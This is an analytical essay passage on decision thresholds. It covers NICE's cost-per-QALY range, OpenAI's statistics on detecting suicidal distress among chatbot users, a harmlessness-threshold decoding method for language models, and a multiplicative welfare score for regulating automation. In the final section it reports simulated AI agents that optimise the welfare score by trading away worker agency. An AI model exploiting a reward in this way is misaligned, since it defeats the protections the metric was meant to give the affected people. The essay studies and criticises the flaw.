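England's health regulator, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), uses a published range to assess new treatments. It compares a treatment's extra cost with the quality-adjusted life years it adds, each equivalent to a year in full health. For about two decades, the standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per year gained. A medicines agreement between Britain and the United States, announced in December 2025, raised it to £25,000 to £35,000.

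This range is a limit on spending, not a welfare floor. NICE does not ask whether each patient has enough, and a treatment can fail the test however ill its patients are. NICE is still a useful example of an institution that must make yes-or-no decisions with uncertain estimates and has declined to give a single cut-off.

Treatments that cost less than the lower figure normally pass. Within the range, NICE's committees consider how certain the estimate is and whether it leaves out important benefits. Above the upper figure, the more a treatment costs, the stronger the case its supporters need. Companies and patients can therefore see from the published range what kind of argument they will have to make, which they could not see from a single number.

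*The Influence of Cost-Effectiveness and Other Factors on NICE Decisions* (Dakin, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) estimated how likely the committees were to reject a treatment under the old range. The chance of rejection was about 25 percent at £27,000 per year gained, 50 percent at £40,000 and 75 percent at £52,000, so the committees were more generous than the published figures suggest. Cost-effectiveness alone correctly predicted 82 percent of decisions. The statistical model assumed a smooth curve, so it could not have revealed a sudden jump at £30,000, but a strict cut-off at that point is hard to reconcile with a 50 percent rejection rate at £40,000.

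As with an interval floor, moving the range is less disruptive than moving a line. When the range rose by £5,000, a treatment at £32,000 went from above it to inside it, and one at £22,000 went from inside it to below it, but none went straight from above to below. The disadvantage is that two treatments at £28,000 can get different answers, for reasons their patients may find hard to predict. This is tolerable for a committee that considers a limited number of treatments and publishes its reasoning. A system that judges millions of people could easily copy the range, but it could not copy the committee's deliberation.

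### Detecting distress in chatbots

AI developers already draw lines like these for their users. When somebody writes to a chatbot about suicide, the system has to recognise the danger and change how it responds. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

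OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the figures considerably. The rarity also makes detection difficult. Suppose 0.15 percent of users are at risk, and a detector flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. Only about 12 percent of the users it flags will be at risk, even though it classifies about 99 percent of all users correctly.

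Whether that is acceptable depends on what action follows. Showing someone a helpline number they don't need does little harm, so a developer can set the action line low. Calling the police needlessly can do more harm. Under the earlier formula, a 12 percent chance of danger justifies an alert if a missed crisis is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is only four times as bad. OpenAI made a similar judgement when it introduced parental controls in September 2025. Trained staff review possible signs of acute distress in teenagers' accounts before contacting parents, and the company accepted some mistaken alerts because it preferred them to not alerting parents at all.

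Some uncertainty remains even with human reviewers. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations, and they agreed with each other between 71 and 77 percent of the time. They were judging whether the chatbot had responded well, not whether the user was in danger. Some of the disagreement may come from vagueness in what counts as a good response, and some from ordinary differences in professional opinion. Even if a model were trained to match one clinician's judgments perfectly, its judgments would still often differ from another clinician's.

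The agreement figures also make a very high score on a safety test hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that its updated model complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91 percent of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent for the previous version. An improvement of this size is probably meaningful, but a model can comply with a company's written standard more than 77 percent of the time even where clinicians would disagree about the standard.

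### A reward threshold for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* describes a method for choosing a model's words that makes responses as helpful as possible while keeping their harmlessness score at or above a threshold. The researchers derived one such threshold, −12, from GPT-4's judgements. The share of harmless responses rose with the score and exceeded 90 percent among responses that scored −12 or higher.

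The quantity that matters changes gradually, but the line turns it into a requirement. GPT-4 judged up to a tenth of the responses above the line harmful and some of those below it harmless. The researchers sorted scores from −36 to 0 into six bins, each six points wide. The line, at −12, is the edge of a bin, so their test cannot show that −12 is better than −11 or −13.

As the method picks each word, it requires only that the *expected* harmlessness score, averaged over the words it might choose, meet the threshold. Suppose two next words are equally likely, and one would lead to a response scoring −4 and the other to a response scoring −20. The average of −12 meets the requirement, but half the time the response would be far below the threshold. The ex-ante view of sufficiency has the same weakness. A designer who cared about each response would also have to check finished responses.

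The researchers also varied the threshold. As they raised it, harmlessness improved somewhat and then levelled off, while helpfulness declined. A plateau like this is a good reason to put a line near the point where it begins, because going further gives up helpfulness for very little gain in harmlessness. Nielsen hoped satiable values would provide this kind of reason for a welfare floor. However, GPT-4 judged both the harmlessness used to choose the threshold and the quality of the final responses, so any consistent mistakes it made would have affected both.

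### An income floor inside a welfare score

In *The Human Utility Factor*, Kandasamy (2026) proposes a welfare score that regulators could use to limit automation. The score multiplies three components (agency, wellbeing and economic stability), so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. Kandasamy intends this to stop good results on one component from offsetting disastrous results on another.

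The agency component contains an income floor, set at a living wage. Let *w* be the average real wage after automation and *w*\* the living wage, both as fractions of the wage before automation. The income factor is

*I* = min(1, *w*/*w*\*).

If wages are at or above the living wage, the factor is 1, and extra pay doesn't raise it. If they are 10 percent below, the factor is 0.9. This floor has a kink but no jump, so a small error in measuring wages produces only a small error in the score.

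The level of the income floor, *w*\*, matters a great deal. Kandasamy sets it at 0.85 in the main calculations. With the paper's other figures, wages fall below that level once automation takes over about 11 of a worker's 40 weekly hours. At 35 hours, wages are about half what they were, and the income factor is 0.59. If a regulator had set *w*\* at 0.5 instead, the factor would still be 1 at 35 hours, so the loss of about half of everyone's wages would not lower the score through this factor. Kandasamy acknowledges that the safeguard works only if the income floor is calibrated correctly.

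Simulations revealed a second problem, which is that the overall welfare score can rise while agency falls. Kandasamy trained AI agents representing industry, government and the population, with the welfare score as their reward. In the version modelled on the United States, the agents pushed automation to between 30 and 40 hours a week. Wellbeing more than doubled, because the formula rewards time with family and rest, but agency fell from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75. The overall score still rose to between 1.4 and 1.7, compared with a baseline of about 1.

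Multiplication had prevented a component from falling to zero without stopping a large fall in one from being outweighed by a larger rise in another. If wellbeing doubles, agency can fall by almost half and the product will still go up. Optimisation found this out quickly, and a floor that people can buy their way past with gains elsewhere gives much weaker protection than the word suggests. (Sufficientarians who reject absolute priority accept some trade-offs of this kind, but they would want to choose the rate.)

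Kandasamy interprets the fall in agency as a sign that wages had dropped below the living wage. The formula does not quite establish that, because agency also falls when fewer people have jobs or when workers lose the hours that automation frees. Agency starts at 0.95 before any automation because 5 percent of people are not employed. A regulator who saw an agency score of 0.7 could not tell from it how much of the fall came from low pay.

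Kandasamy recommends a separate legal minimum for redistribution, which in this model means the share of freed hours that goes to family, rest and learning. This would prevent some of the worst outcomes. But the wage formula does not include that share, so a country could meet the minimum while wages stayed below the living wage. Checking wages directly would be simpler, and it would stop gains in free time from offsetting low wages. Regulators would then need to defend 0.85 in public and decide whether an economy at 0.84 should have to halt automation while one at 0.86 may continue.
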